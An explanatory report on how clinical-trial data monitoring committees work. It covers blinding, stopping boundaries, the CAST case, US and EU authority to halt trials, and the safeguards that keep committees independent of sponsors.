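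Blinding can also fail without anyone opening a code. In an earlier trial of aldesleukin that Zhao and colleagues cite, most participants developed a painless red rash at the injection site. A nurse who sees the same rash on a LILACS patient can make a good guess at the treatment. Laboratory results can be just as revealing. The investigators hope aldesleukin will raise the number of regulatory T cells, a type of immune cell, by at least 75%, so a large rise in one patient would be a strong clue.

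### Open and closed sessions

DMCs have a routine for talking to the sponsor without revealing how the treatments compare. FDA describes a report in two parts. The open part covers recruitment, dropouts, ineligible patients and late data for all treatment groups combined, and the closed part compares the groups.

Meetings follow the same division. The sponsor's staff, investigators and FDA representatives may attend the open session, where they can explain problems at the sites or report news from other trials. They then leave, and the DMC discusses the comparison in a closed session with only the statistician who prepared it. Afterwards, the members may call the sponsor back to hear their recommendation. If a sponsor insists on attending the closed session, FDA advises that the DMC should be able to hold an executive session for members alone.

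The statistician who prepares the closed report sees all the unblinded data but has no vote. Leaked interim results can damage a trial even when the treatment is safe. FDA considers the data safest with a statistical group that has no other role in the trial and no important ties to the sponsor. It generally discourages sponsors from giving the work to their own employees, but accepts this if secure procedures keep the results from everyone else in the company.

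### Repeated looks and statistical boundaries

A DMC in a large trial may compare the groups every few months for years. Suppose the drug has no effect, and the DMC takes a difference seriously if chance alone would produce one at least that large only 5% of the time. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with a single look, about 8% with two evenly spaced looks at the accumulating data, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. It rises because results vary widely by chance, especially early on, and each extra look is another opportunity to find a large difference. About half of these false alarms would suggest harm, and the rest benefit.

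Checking many side effects also makes false alarms more likely. If a DMC compares 20 unrelated types of side effect at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It can name a few worrying effects in advance and give them more weight, but as FDA points out, nobody can predict every side effect.

Statisticians deal with repeated looks by setting boundaries, which are thresholds that the difference must cross at each look. They measure the difference in standard errors, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For two groups of equal size, the number of standard errors is roughly

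Z = (a − b) / √(a + b),

where a and b are the deaths in each group. If 40 people have died in one group and 20 in the other, Z is 20/√60, or about 2.6. A single look at the 5% level requires 1.96.

A common version of the Haybittle–Peto boundary requires a difference of three standard errors at every interim look and about 1.96 at the end, so 40 deaths against 20 would not cross it before the final analysis. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts much higher and falls as the data accumulate. With five evenly spaced looks, it requires 4.56 standard errors, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. Forty deaths against 20 would narrowly miss it at the third look and cross it at the fourth.

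High early thresholds make sense for benefit, because a false positive could put a useless drug on the market. DMCs often accept weaker evidence of harm, because waiting could hurt participants and doctors can keep using the old drug without proof that the new one is dangerous. FDA notes an exception when the drug appears to work, since the DMC may then need a more precise estimate of a side effect to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk.

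*Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005) describes a British lung cancer trial that stopped early. The trial compared an oral drug, etoposide, with standard intravenous chemotherapy, and its data monitoring committee had no formal stopping rule. The interim results showed a death rate about 35% higher on the oral drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 79%), only about two standard errors from no difference. But the oral drug was also more toxic to the blood and relieved symptoms no better, and the committee recommended closing recruitment at 339 of a planned 450 patients.

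Almost all experts regard boundaries as guidelines, according to Grant and colleagues. A DMC may want a trial to continue even after the difference has crossed the boundary for benefit, for instance because a safety problem has just appeared. It has less freedom to stop for benefit before the difference reaches the boundary, because the trial then loses its protection against false positives and the result may be hard to interpret.

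### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats are about four times as likely to die as those who do not. In the 1980s doctors increasingly gave such patients encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress the extra beats very well, and many believed the drugs must also save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this by comparing encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, with placebo.

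*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes in detail what the trial's DMC saw. The investigators expected a benefit and had designed the trial to test only for that. At its first meeting, in March 1987, the DMC asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned to require and added a matching boundary for harm. It made the harm boundary advisory so that members could use their judgement. In January 1988 the members chose to review results with the treatment groups identified only by codes, hoping to stay objective, but agreed that they could unblind themselves whenever they needed to.

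The first results came in September 1988, with the groups labelled Drug X and Drug Y. There had been three sudden deaths among 576 patients on Drug X and 19 among 571 on Drug Y. A committee with only pooled data would have had little reason to worry, since it would have seen 22 sudden deaths in 1,147 patients, or about 2%, in a trial whose designers expected 11% over three years. With the coded groups, the committee could see a difference of 3.4 standard errors by the formula above, but not whether it favoured the treatment.

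The DMC decided to stay blinded and meet again in six months. Only about 5% of the deaths it expected by the end of the trial had occurred, and CAST was meant to study long-term use.

In late January 1989 the coordinating centre, which compiled the data every month, told the NHLBI that the results had become more extreme. The institute saw unblinded tables on 13 February. In a conference call on 2 March, the DMC learned which group was which, and that patients were dying on the active drugs. Its members asked for the treatment codes to be checked and the clinics to be searched for unreported deaths.

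By the meeting on 16 and 17 April, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of sudden cardiac death, compared with nine on the matching placebos. Deaths from all causes totalled 56 on the two drugs and 22 on placebo. The DMC recommended dropping both drugs and told the NHLBI the same day. It let moricizine continue, because few patients had taken it and the early trend slightly favoured it.

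In the final figures for the two drugs, 56 of 755 patients on active treatment had died, compared with 25 of 743 on placebo. Journal Watch (1991), like many summaries, reported 63 and 26 deaths. The table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce shows that those totals include eight people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, seven on the drugs and one on placebo.

In April, sudden deaths differed between the groups by about 3.7 standard errors, after roughly 15% of the expected events. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required a difference of more than five standard errors at that stage, so a DMC applying it strictly to harm would have kept patients on the drugs. CAST used a boundary that was less strict early in the trial, and the difference had crossed it.

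Late reports were also a problem. The difference in September 1988 would already have crossed the boundary for harm, but some deaths had not yet reached the database. With those included, the count would have been 22 against 10, a difference of 2.1 standard errors. If the DMC had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened as the missing reports arrived.

Moricizine continued in a second trial, CAST-II. In CAST every patient had taken an active drug during a trial period before randomisation, so nobody could tell how many of the deaths in that period were due to the drugs. CAST-II added a placebo group to this period, which lasted two weeks. In April 1991 the DMC, again working from codes, saw 12 sudden deaths in one group during those weeks and three in the other. It unblinded itself at the meeting and found that all 12 were on moricizine. The difference had not crossed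 the boundary, so the members voted to continue and to meet again in three months. In July the count was 15 to three, and the chance that the main study would ever show a benefit had fallen below 10%, so they recommended stopping.

### Whether monitors should be blinded

In *Masked Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, Meinert (1998) argued that no monitoring committee should work from data that identify the treatment groups only by codes. He accepted that blinding may make members more objective, but thought it also makes them less competent, and that competence matters more when patients are at risk.

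His main point is that members who see coded results have to respond in the same way to a difference whichever group it favours, although they would need much more evidence to stop for benefit than for harm. Before acting on a difference, they also need further analyses to see whether something else could explain it. When the results are coded, they need two sets of these analyses, one in case the drug is helping and another in case it is harming.

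Meinert also thought that blinding tends to become permanent even when members are free to lift it. Members hesitate to ask for the treatment codes because asking looks like a first step towards changing the trial, and the argument over whether to ask can last several meetings. Meanwhile, some members will have guessed from side effects which group is getting which treatment, and have to talk as if they had not.

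The September meeting of the CAST committee supports his point about direction. If Drug Y had been the placebo, 19 deaths against three would have been an encouraging early sign and no reason to stop. But Drug Y was the active treatment, so patients outside the trial were taking drugs that might be killing them. A DMC that knew this could have ordered the search for missing deaths in September rather than March. The results would not have justified stopping at once, because the corrected difference fell short of the stopping boundary, but few committees would then have waited six months for the next meeting. The codes probably delayed the investigation more than they delayed a sound decision to stop.

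His claim about reluctance fits less well. The members left the codes closed in September, but they learned the treatments in a single call in March 1989 and unblinded themselves during the meeting in April 1991. In 1991 they knew that moricizine was the suspected drug and still continued for three months, so knowing the treatment did not determine how much evidence they needed.

FDA recommends that DMCs have access to the actual treatment assignments, although there is a reasonable case for coding the groups. Members who believed in the drugs, as many cardiologists did in 1988, might have dismissed the deaths as bad luck once they knew which group was which. A coded report also reveals less if it is lost. FDA acknowledges both arguments. But a telltale side effect could identify the drug, so to keep the codes secure, a statistician might have to label the groups differently for side effects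 and for benefits. Members could then no longer weigh one against the other, the task FDA regards as their most critical responsibility.

Grant and colleagues also concluded, from a literature review, surveys and interviews with experienced members, that the disadvantages of blinded analyses seem to outweigh the advantages. Yet in one of their own cases, a blinded DMC recommended stopping a trial of two treatments for breathing problems in premature babies. The DMC did not know which group had received which treatment, but it saw that 31 of 100 babies in one group had died before leaving hospital, compared with 14 of 99 in the other. Both treatments were already standard in the UK, so a large difference in either direction was a reason to stop, which is rarely true when a new drug is tested against a placebo.

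Some placebo-controlled trials still keep the DMC blinded. The protocol for *Atorvastatin for reduction of 28-day mortality in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* labels the groups A and B, and a research director outside the study keeps the key in a closed envelope. The director opens it only if the DMC decides to unmask the groups for safety. The members must therefore recognise a safety problem before they know which group took the drug.

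FDA describes a more practical compromise that many data monitoring committees use. The printed report identifies the treatment groups by code, and the statistician sends the members the key separately. Anyone who finds the report without the key learns little, but members can look up the treatments as soon as they see a difference between the groups.

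## Who can stop a trial and who can let it continue

Even when the members of a DMC know which group is doing worse, they usually have to persuade the sponsor to act. Other parties can stop a trial, or part of one, on their own authority. The table shows the main US and EU rules. FDA's rules are in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR).

| Party | What it can stop | How fast | Basis | Can it restart the trial? |
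|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Dosing at one site | At once | 21 CFR 312.66; EU Article 54; ICH E6(R3) | Only at that site, if nobody else has halted the trial |
| Dose-escalation committee | The next increase, and often all dosing | At its meeting, or at once under a stopping rule | The protocol | Yes, within the protocol's conditions |
| DMC | Usually nothing directly | Can advise the same day | Its charter | No, it can only recommend |
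| Sponsor | The whole trial | At once; in the US, within five working days of finding an unreasonable risk | 21 CFR 312.56(d); EU Articles 37 and 38 | Yes, but often only with a regulator's permission |
| Ethics committee | Research it has approved | No fixed deadline | 21 CFR 56.113 | It can restore its own approval |
| Regulator | Any trial in its territory | By telephone if necessary | 21 CFR 312.42 and 312.44; EU Article 77 | It can permit a restart but not compel one |

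### Investigators

A doctor who sees a participant collapse during an infusion can stop it without asking anyone. US investigators normally need the ethics committee's approval to change anything in a trial, but federal regulations (eCFR) make an exception for changes that remove an apparent immediate hazard.

The European Union's clinical trials regulation (536/2014) requires the sponsor and the investigator to take urgent safety measures if an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. The sponsor then has up to seven days to notify the countries concerned. In the UK, regulation 30 of the 2004 clinical trials regulations lets the sponsor or investigator take urgent safety measures first and report them to the MHRA and the ethics committee afterwards.

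An investigator can also take a whole site out of the trial. Under ICH E6(R3), as published by the European Medicines Agency, an investigator who does this without the sponsor's agreement should promptly give a detailed explanation to the sponsor, the ethics committee and the regulators. The trial continues at the other sites, but the parties that receive the explanation can stop it there too.

### Dose-escalation committees

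A dose-escalation committee gets its authority from the trial protocol, and the law gives that authority some force. EU law requires sponsors and investigators to follow the protocol, and a sponsor must report within seven days any breach likely to have a significant effect on participants' safety. In the United States, the FDA can move to end a sponsor's permission to test a drug if a trial departs substantially from its protocol. A sponsor that raised the dose without the committee's consent would therefore risk regulatory action.

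The committee can restart dosing only after a pause that the protocol provides for. The EU defines a temporary halt as an interruption "not provided in the protocol", according to *Temporary halt*, a page from CCMO, the Dutch central committee on research involving human subjects. After a temporary halt, the sponsor has to follow the legal rules for restarting.

### DMCs and sponsors

Under the ICH definition quoted in ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, the sponsor decides whether a trial stops or continues. One reason is that the sponsor may have results from other studies that the committee has not seen.

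The sponsor usually has not seen the comparison between the treatment groups. If the data monitoring committee recommends stopping the trial, a sponsor that disagrees must either overrule the committee without seeing the evidence or ask for the unblinded results, which could compromise the rest of the trial.

Under US law (section 312.56(d)), a sponsor that determines that its drug presents an "unreasonable and significant risk" must discontinue the trials that present that risk as soon as possible, and within five working days at most. It must also notify FDA, every ethics committee and every investigator who has ever taken part, and account for the remaining stock. The five days run from the sponsor's determination rather than the DMC's recommendation, so a sponsor that spent three weeks debating the recommendation could argue that the five days had not yet started.

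Other rules make such a delay risky. The sponsor must review safety evidence as it arrives, and in its 2006 guidance, FDA asks sponsors to tell it about DMC recommendations that concern safety. FDA can end a sponsor's permission to test the drug if the sponsor fails to make a required safety report. FDA officials can also inspect and copy any of the sponsor's records that relate to a trial. These would include DMC minutes in its files, so an inspector may later read a warning that the sponsor rejected.

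DMC members can also resign. If several left at once, the sponsor would have to find replacements and explain the departures to investigators and ethics committees. But members usually owe the sponsor confidentiality, so they may be unable to say publicly why they left, and their replacements might be more compliant. Resignation is probably more useful as a threat than as a way to protect participants.

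A DMC has more influence when it can reach the authorities without going through the sponsor. In March 2021, AstraZeneca reported 79% efficacy in the US trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. The board overseeing the trial then told the company and US health agencies that the announcement might have relied on outdated data, and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases published the concern within a day. Later that week, the company issued an updated figure of 76%. The dispute was about reporting rather than stopping a trial, but it shows how quickly a company may respond when a DMC's criticism becomes public.

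The EU rules on restarting a trial depend on why the sponsor halted it. After a halt for safety reasons, the sponsor must notify the countries concerned within 15 days, and a restart counts as a substantial modification that needs their authorisation. After a halt for other reasons, such as a shortage of the drug, the sponsor can resume without authorisation and report the restart within 15 days. This gives sponsors some incentive to describe a doubtful case as a supply problem. A trial that stays halted for two years counts as ended.

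### Ethics committees

Section 56.113 of the eCFR allows a US institutional review board to suspend or terminate its approval of a trial if the researchers are not following its requirements or if participants have suffered unexpected serious harm. The board must give its reasons and promptly report the decision to the investigator, the institution and the FDA.

Officials at the hospital or university may reject research that the board has approved. They may not approve research without the board's approval, so they cannot overrule a refusal.

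The board may learn of a danger late. It must review each trial at least once a year, or more often if the risk warrants it, but between reviews it depends largely on investigators' reports. The regulations set no deadline for suspending a trial, though many institutions let the chair do so without waiting for a meeting. A board can withdraw only its own approval, so when several boards oversee a trial, some sites may continue after others have stopped.

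### Regulators

*Clinical holds and requests for modification* (Code of Federal Regulations, section 312.42, 2010) defines a clinical hold as an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends an ongoing one. During a hold, no new participants may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

FDA's grounds for putting a phase 1 trial on hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading information about the drug and too little information to judge the risk. The agency can also hold a later-phase trial if its design is clearly inadequate for its aims. Before imposing a hold, FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone and has 30 days to explain it in writing.

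FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026) describes how its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which regulates vaccines and gene therapies, decides whether to put a trial on hold. Reviewers identify a problem, their branch chief has to agree that the problem could justify a hold, and the director of the clinical division makes the final decision. The centre can also impose a partial hold, for example by stopping one part of a protocol while the rest continues.

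A sponsor may normally begin testing a new drug 30 days after FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. But once FDA places a trial on hold, the trial cannot resume until the agency allows it. FDA must reply within 30 days of receiving the sponsor's complete response, but the sponsor cannot restart the trial even if FDA misses that deadline. The sponsor can ask for reconsideration, but the trial remains on hold in the meantime.

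FDA can go further if continuing the trial presents an immediate and substantial danger. The director of the responsible centre must then terminate the sponsor's permission to test the drug, at once and in writing. The sponsor gets a hearing afterwards on whether FDA should reinstate the permission.

Under Article 77 of the EU regulation, each country can revoke a trial's authorisation, suspend the trial or require changes, but only on its own territory. Unless it needs to act immediately, it must first ask the sponsor or the investigator for an opinion, due within seven days. It then informs the other countries, which make their own decisions, so a trial can stop in France and continue in Germany.

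### Two protocols compared

*Protocol of the RADIO-STAR trial* (Bussmann, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of radiotherapy for dangerous heart rhythms. The doctors aim the radiation at the stellate ganglia, clusters of nerve cells near the base of the neck that help drive the heart. They plan to treat 13 patients, starting at a total dose of 24 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) and rising in steps to a maximum of 33. At least six weeks must pass between the last patient at one dose and the first at the next.

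If a serious adverse event is found at a follow-up visit, nobody else receives radiotherapy until an independent safety committee has reviewed it. The committee, made up of a cardiologist and a cancer specialist, also decides whether the treatment caused the event. If it did, the affected patient receives no more radiation, and later patients receive a lower dose with no further escalation. Because treatment stops before anyone has determined the cause, an investigator cannot keep the trial going just by blaming the patient's underlying illness.

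RADIO-STAR also stops enrolling if four of the first eight patients have serious events caused by the treatment. The investigators want to show that the true rate of these events is below 34%, but if each patient's risk were exactly 34%, this rule would stop enrolment only 27% of the time. Even if the treatment seriously harmed half of all patients, the rule would fail to stop enrolment 36% of the time. The pause after each event protects patients much better.

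A second protocol separates the review from the decision. *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study* (Pang, Macneil and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of melatonin in newborn babies with brain injury from a lack of oxygen. A data and safety monitoring board (another name for a DMC) reviews the first baby at each dose before a second can join. After the third baby, it recommends raising, repeating or lowering the dose, or stopping the trial. It is the only oversight body that sees individual babies' data.

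An independent trial steering committee makes the decision. If it disagrees with the board, the two meet, and if they still cannot agree, they must seek advice from the MHRA. The protocol is less clear about advice to stop. It gives the steering committee the final say on whether the trial continues, but it also lists a board recommendation to terminate for safety reasons among its stopping rules. Read literally, that rule would make the recommendation binding.

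In ACUMEN, a death that doctors attribute to the drug immediately stops recruitment at that dose until both groups have reviewed the death. Halting after every serious event would be difficult because babies with this condition are often gravely ill whatever treatment they receive, so Pang and colleagues have to rely more on doctors' judgements about cause.

Notifying hospitals in time is another practical problem. Babies must receive their first dose within six hours of birth, at any time of day, but the sponsor sends formal notices only during working hours. A hospital could enrol a baby on a Saturday before it hears about a death on Friday night. The sponsor can reduce this risk by closing the dose in the online enrolment system, so that the hospital can't assign it to another baby.

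### Intellia's gene-editing trials

In October 2025 the US company Intellia was running two late-stage trials of nexiguran ziclumeran. This gene-editing treatment switches off a gene in the liver to treat transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart and nerves. On 24 October a patient treated on 30 September went into hospital with severe liver problems. The event met the protocol's criteria for a pause, and on 27 October Intellia announced that it had stopped dosing in both trials. FDA placed both on clinical hold on 29 October. The patient died in early November.

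The sponsor acted first, under a rule it had written in advance, and FDA followed two days later. Under FDA's procedure, when a sponsor reports that it has stopped a trial for safety, the biologics centre may impose a hold without first trying to resolve the matter with the sponsor. The hold prevents the sponsor from restarting dosing without FDA's permission. FDA lifted the hold on the smaller trial in January 2026 and kept the larger one on hold for longer.

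The treatment is a single infusion that makes a permanent change, so the halt could protect only people who had not yet received it. For the hundreds already treated, the useful response was closer liver monitoring.

### When the parties disagreed

The sponsor of the CONVINCE trial stopped it two years early for commercial reasons, not for safety. The trial was meant to show that verapamil was as good as two standard drugs, atenolol and hydrochlorothiazide, and it enrolled more than 16,000 people with high blood pressure. Black, Elliott and colleagues reported in 2003 that there were 364 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in the verapamil group and 365 in the other. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.18, which was too wide to show that verapamil was as good as the standard drugs.

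In an editorial published with the results, Psaty and Rennie argued that stopping research to save money breaks a pact with the participants, who accept risks so that doctors can learn. The argument is persuasive, but the law does little to prevent this. A regulator can forbid a sponsor to continue a trial but has no comparable power to make it keep paying for one. Under the EU regulation, a sponsor that ends a trial for reasons unrelated to safety or benefit has three main duties: to give those reasons, arrange any necessary follow-up and publish a summary of the results.

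Argos Therapeutics, by contrast, continued a trial against its DMC's advice. The ADAPT trial tested rocapuldencel-T, an immune treatment made from each patient's own cells and tumour, in advanced kidney cancer. In February 2017 the DMC recommended stopping because the trial was unlikely to show that the treatment prolonged life. Argos discussed the results with FDA and kept the trial going, hoping that a benefit would appear later, but none did. In the final results, median survival was 27.7 months with the treatment and 32.4 months without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

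The DMC's advice in ADAPT concerned futility rather than danger, which made it easier to reject. It is hard to find a clear public case of a sponsor refusing to stop after its DMC warned of serious harm. Perhaps sponsors almost always comply, but DMC discussions are confidential, so a refusal might never become public.

A sponsor can also be more cautious than its DMC. In late 2003, the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative, a large US trial of hormone treatment, could not agree whether to stop the part testing oestrogen alone. NIH, the sponsor, stopped the treatment in February 2004 because oestrogen increased the risk of stroke and did not protect the heart.

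### Whether one objection should be enough

FDA, the sponsor and the ethics committee can each stop a trial, at least at the sites they cover. An investigator can stop it at one site, and the DMC usually cannot stop it. Continuing does not require everyone's agreement. Between formal approvals, the trial goes on unless a party with the authority to stop it does so.

There is a good case for giving several parties a veto, because together they catch more dangers, but they also stop more safe trials. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each notices a real danger half the time and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe trials. At least one of them will catch a real danger 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), but about 27% of safe trials will be stopped by a false alarm (1 − 0.9³).

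| Who must object to halt the trial | Dangerous trials halted | Safe trials halted |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, working alone | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 50% | 3% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Whether the extra halts are worthwhile depends on how common real dangers are. If 50 of every 1,000 reviews involve a real danger, a single reviewer would catch 25 and cause 95 needless halts. Three reviewers with a veto each would catch about 44 and cause about 257 needless halts. That is between eight and nine more needless halts for each additional danger caught.

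A hold is easier to justify in dose escalation, where a pause does little harm, than in a late trial of a drug that works, where it can take patients off a treatment that is helping them. Restarting may also take longer than the review, since each party that halted the trial must be satisfied before dosing resumes.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but they often read the same listings from the same database. Suppose the listings contain the crucial evidence in only 60% of dangerous trials, and each reviewer spots it five times out of six when it is there. Each reviewer still catches half of the dangerous trials, but the three together catch just under 60%. Adding more reviewers could not raise the figure above 60%, because none of them can find evidence that is missing from the listings.

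All three reviewers may also raise the same false alarm, for example when a database error makes a safe drug look dangerous. If they always reached the same conclusion, three reviewers would catch no more dangers than one and cause no more needless halts.

Another reviewer therefore adds most when they have information the others lack. The investigator has examined the participants, and the DMC can compare the treatment groups. FDA may know about similar drugs from other companies, and sometimes about a fault in the sponsor's own product that the sponsor cannot see. For example, a supplier can send FDA confidential details of an ingredient or component in a master file. If FDA finds a problem there, it tells the sponsor that the file does not support the trial and may name the general subject, but it gives the details only to the supplier.

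## How committees are kept independent of the sponsor

Adding another reviewer helps little if the sponsor can influence every reviewer's conclusions. The sponsor can do this without asking for a favourable verdict, because it usually chooses a committee's members, pays them, helps write their rules and supplies their data. In its 2006 guidance, FDA accepts that a data monitoring committee is rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor, and treats independence as a matter of degree.

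### Choosing and paying the members

A sponsor that wants little opposition can appoint agreeable people. FDA's guidance leaves appointments to the sponsor or the trial's steering committee, and the sponsor often picks the chair. In 2015 the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a US public-private partnership, brought together about 60 specialists to discuss data monitoring committees. According to CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015), most members are chosen through a recommendation or earlier service, and the sponsor usually approaches them directly. The specialists also wanted the sponsor and the chair to check that candidates have a "collaborative personality". A group that has to reach agreement needs such people, but a sponsor could use the same test to reject someone who objected too often in an earlier trial.

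Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017), in *Data monitoring committees*, report the views of another expert panel, with members from universities, industry and government. The panel thinks it is acceptable for a sponsor to recruit and pay committee members, but suggests that a trial's academic leaders could recruit them and its data centre could pay their fees. The sponsor would still provide the money but would not appoint the members.

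*A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes how four drug companies shared a committee for a set of drug-safety studies and paid its members through a contract research organisation. Finding candidates without ties to the companies was hard, because all four had worked for years with many of the leading endocrinologists. In hindsight, they could have left the search to the contractor or a professional society. The studies were observational, so the committee did not have to protect participants, but a sponsor looking for experts in a small field faces the same difficulty.

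### Financial and intellectual interests

A committee member who owns shares in the sponsor gains if the drug succeeds, which is why FDA advises against ongoing financial ties to the sponsor beyond the fee for serving on the committee. FDA's 2024 draft guidance extends this advice to ties with the sponsor's direct competitors, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). The extension makes sense because a competitor's consultant could gain if the trial fails.

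Committee members can also have biases that are not financial. FDA advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatments, or the trial's own investigators, who might recruit differently if they knew the early results. Some specialists at the CTTI meeting thought academic commitments could distort judgement even more than financial ones.

These rules, if applied strictly, can exclude the people who know most about a disease. When FDA invited comments on the 2024 draft, the US drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, asked for more flexibility because so few people are qualified to serve. The South Korean drug company Samsung Bioepis argued that disclosure could sometimes be enough (Hayes, 2024, *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*). CTTI (2025) accepts disclosure for minor connections, such as service several years earlier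 on a DMC for another of the sponsor's products. It also recommends that members declare any new ties at every meeting and resign if necessary.

Disclosure is a weaker safeguard when the sponsor helps to judge the conflict, because a company has little reason to object to a member who favours its drug. Participants at the CTTI meeting also discussed balancing interests across the committee, but that balance can disappear when one member misses a meeting. Excluding anyone with a substantial interest is safer wherever other experts are available. If none are available, as may happen in a rare disease, an outsider such as FDA could review the disclosures before the trial starts.

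### Keeping interim results from the sponsor

A sponsor that has not seen how the groups compare can change a trial on scientific grounds. For example, a better test for the disease may appear halfway through, and the sponsor may want to use it to measure the main outcome. A sponsor that had seen the comparison might choose the test on which its drug is ahead, and nobody could measure the resulting bias. Keeping interim results confidential also protects the sponsor, because it is less likely to face questions about share trading if it has not seen them.

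Committee members compare the trial groups in closed sessions, without the sponsor's staff. Fleming and colleagues prefer to begin meetings with a closed session, so that members can agree on their questions before hearing the sponsor's account of the trial. The secrecy has to be strict because, as FDA warns, even someone who says nothing may reveal results through a facial expression.

A separate statistical group helps keep knowledge of the results from influencing changes to the trial. Traditionally, the trial's main statistician also prepared the DMC's reports, and FDA thinks this has mostly worked well. But if the trial needs changing, that statistician is probably the only person on the management team who knows the results and can see which change would help the drug. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024) explain in *How to Run DMC?* that FDA's 2024 draft recommends that the statistician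 be "clearly firewalled" and have no part in changing the trial.

Outside statisticians also depend on the sponsor for work. Fleming and colleagues note a concern that organisations that both run a trial and analyse it for the DMC lose business if the DMC recommends stopping. An outsider may also know the trial less well. The separation fails if the statistician has to ask the sponsor for data or money each time the DMC wants another table, because a sudden request for every liver test, for example, would reveal what the members were worried about. To avoid this, Fleming and colleagues want the statistical group to hold all the trial data from the start and have a budget for unplanned analyses. CTTI recommends that DMCs be free to request such analyses, and extra meetings, without notifying the sponsor.

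### Charters, indemnity and removal

A fixed charter stops a sponsor from changing the committee's rules once the results look bad. But the sponsor often drafts the charter and can write its own preferences into it. Fleming and colleagues describe charters that limit the number of meetings, restrict what the reports may contain, or confine the committee to safety data. They want the committee to help lead the drafting, and they prefer a short statement of principles to a long list of procedures.

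They also prefer consensus to voting, because discussion draws out what each member knows. That is reasonable, but colleagues can persuade a lone dissenter to agree, and a report of consensus would not mention that member's doubts. The minutes could record any remaining disagreement without a formal vote on everything.

*Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 charters from public and commercial trials with criteria published in 2005. The charters broadly met the criteria. The researchers used charters they could readily obtain, and sponsors with restrictive charters may be less willing to share them.

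Indemnity, a promise to cover a member's legal costs and damages, addresses the fear of being sued. Participants might claim that a DMC should have stopped a trial sooner, or investors that it stopped one without good reason. Fleming and colleagues report that lawsuits have been rare, though several members were sued or had to give evidence over about a decade.

Panellists widely rejected three kinds of contract term. One requires members to indemnify the sponsor. Another covers members only if they use the sponsor's lawyers, even though the sponsor may want to blame the committee. The third withdraws cover for negligence without specifying who decides whether a member was negligent. Fleming and colleagues would withdraw cover only if a court found gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Some panellists worried that such generous cover might encourage reckless decisions, but others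 pointed out that car insurance usually covers negligent drivers, apparently without making them drive much worse.

Even in NIH-funded trials, DMC members may need liability cover from their university or the trial's data centre, because US law bars federal agencies from indemnifying people who are not government employees.

A sponsor could also dismiss a member who keeps objecting. The 2024 draft recommends procedures for removing members or disbanding a DMC, including telling FDA the reasons. This would make a dismissal during a safety dispute hard to hide. But even if FDA adopts the draft, a sponsor could wait for the trial to end and never invite the member again.

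### Company staff on dose-escalation committees

Most of these protections are designed for committees that deliberate without the sponsor, but on a dose-escalation committee the sponsor's staff often help make the decision. They know the animal results, the earlier cohorts and how the drug behaves in the body, and they can meet within days of the last blood test. The sponsor is also legally responsible for the trial and cannot hand that responsibility to outsiders.

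Confidentiality matters less in many early trials. If everyone takes the drug, the investigators and the sponsor already know the results. In its 2006 guidance, FDA therefore expects early trials to need an independent data monitoring committee (DMC) only infrequently. It makes an exception for unusually risky treatments, and suggests considering a DMC when the investigator is also the manufacturer or sponsor.

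The argument against company staff is that they have an interest in continuing. Halting escalation may end a project they have spent years on, and a small company may have no other drug. Even honest employees can become attached to a plan. For trials of drugs that treat symptoms, FDA considers internal monitoring groups satisfactory in most cases, but thinks outside advisers may notice some problems sooner because they are less committed to the development plan.

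There are several ways to keep the company's knowledge while limiting its influence. The simplest is to add an independent member, as Kosov and colleagues suggest. On a committee of six, the other five can outvote that person, but they have to explain their reasoning to someone with nothing to gain. An outside chair has more influence, because the chair can refuse to open the discussion until any missing data arrive, but the company's members could still outvote the chair.

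The Bristol hospital's procedure already lets investigators veto doses for local participants, but investigators may want the trial to succeed for the sake of their careers or their hospital's income. Giving the independent member a veto would deal with this conflict of interest better, though it would cause some needless delays.

Merck uses a less independent arrangement for early trials that have no outside DMC. According to Fleming and colleagues, a standing committee of the company's clinical, statistical and regulatory staff monitors these trials. Committee members do not lead the trials they monitor, which removes personal attachment to a particular trial, but they all still work for Merck.

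### The FDA's rule for expansion cohorts

FDA's *Expansion Cohorts* (2022) advises on cancer trials that begin with dose escalation and then add three or more groups under the same protocol. One group might test the drug in lung cancer while another tests a different dosing schedule. A conventional phase 1 trial is expected to enrol 20 to 80 people, but these trials have enrolled from a few hundred to more than 1,000, often when little was known about the drug's side effects.

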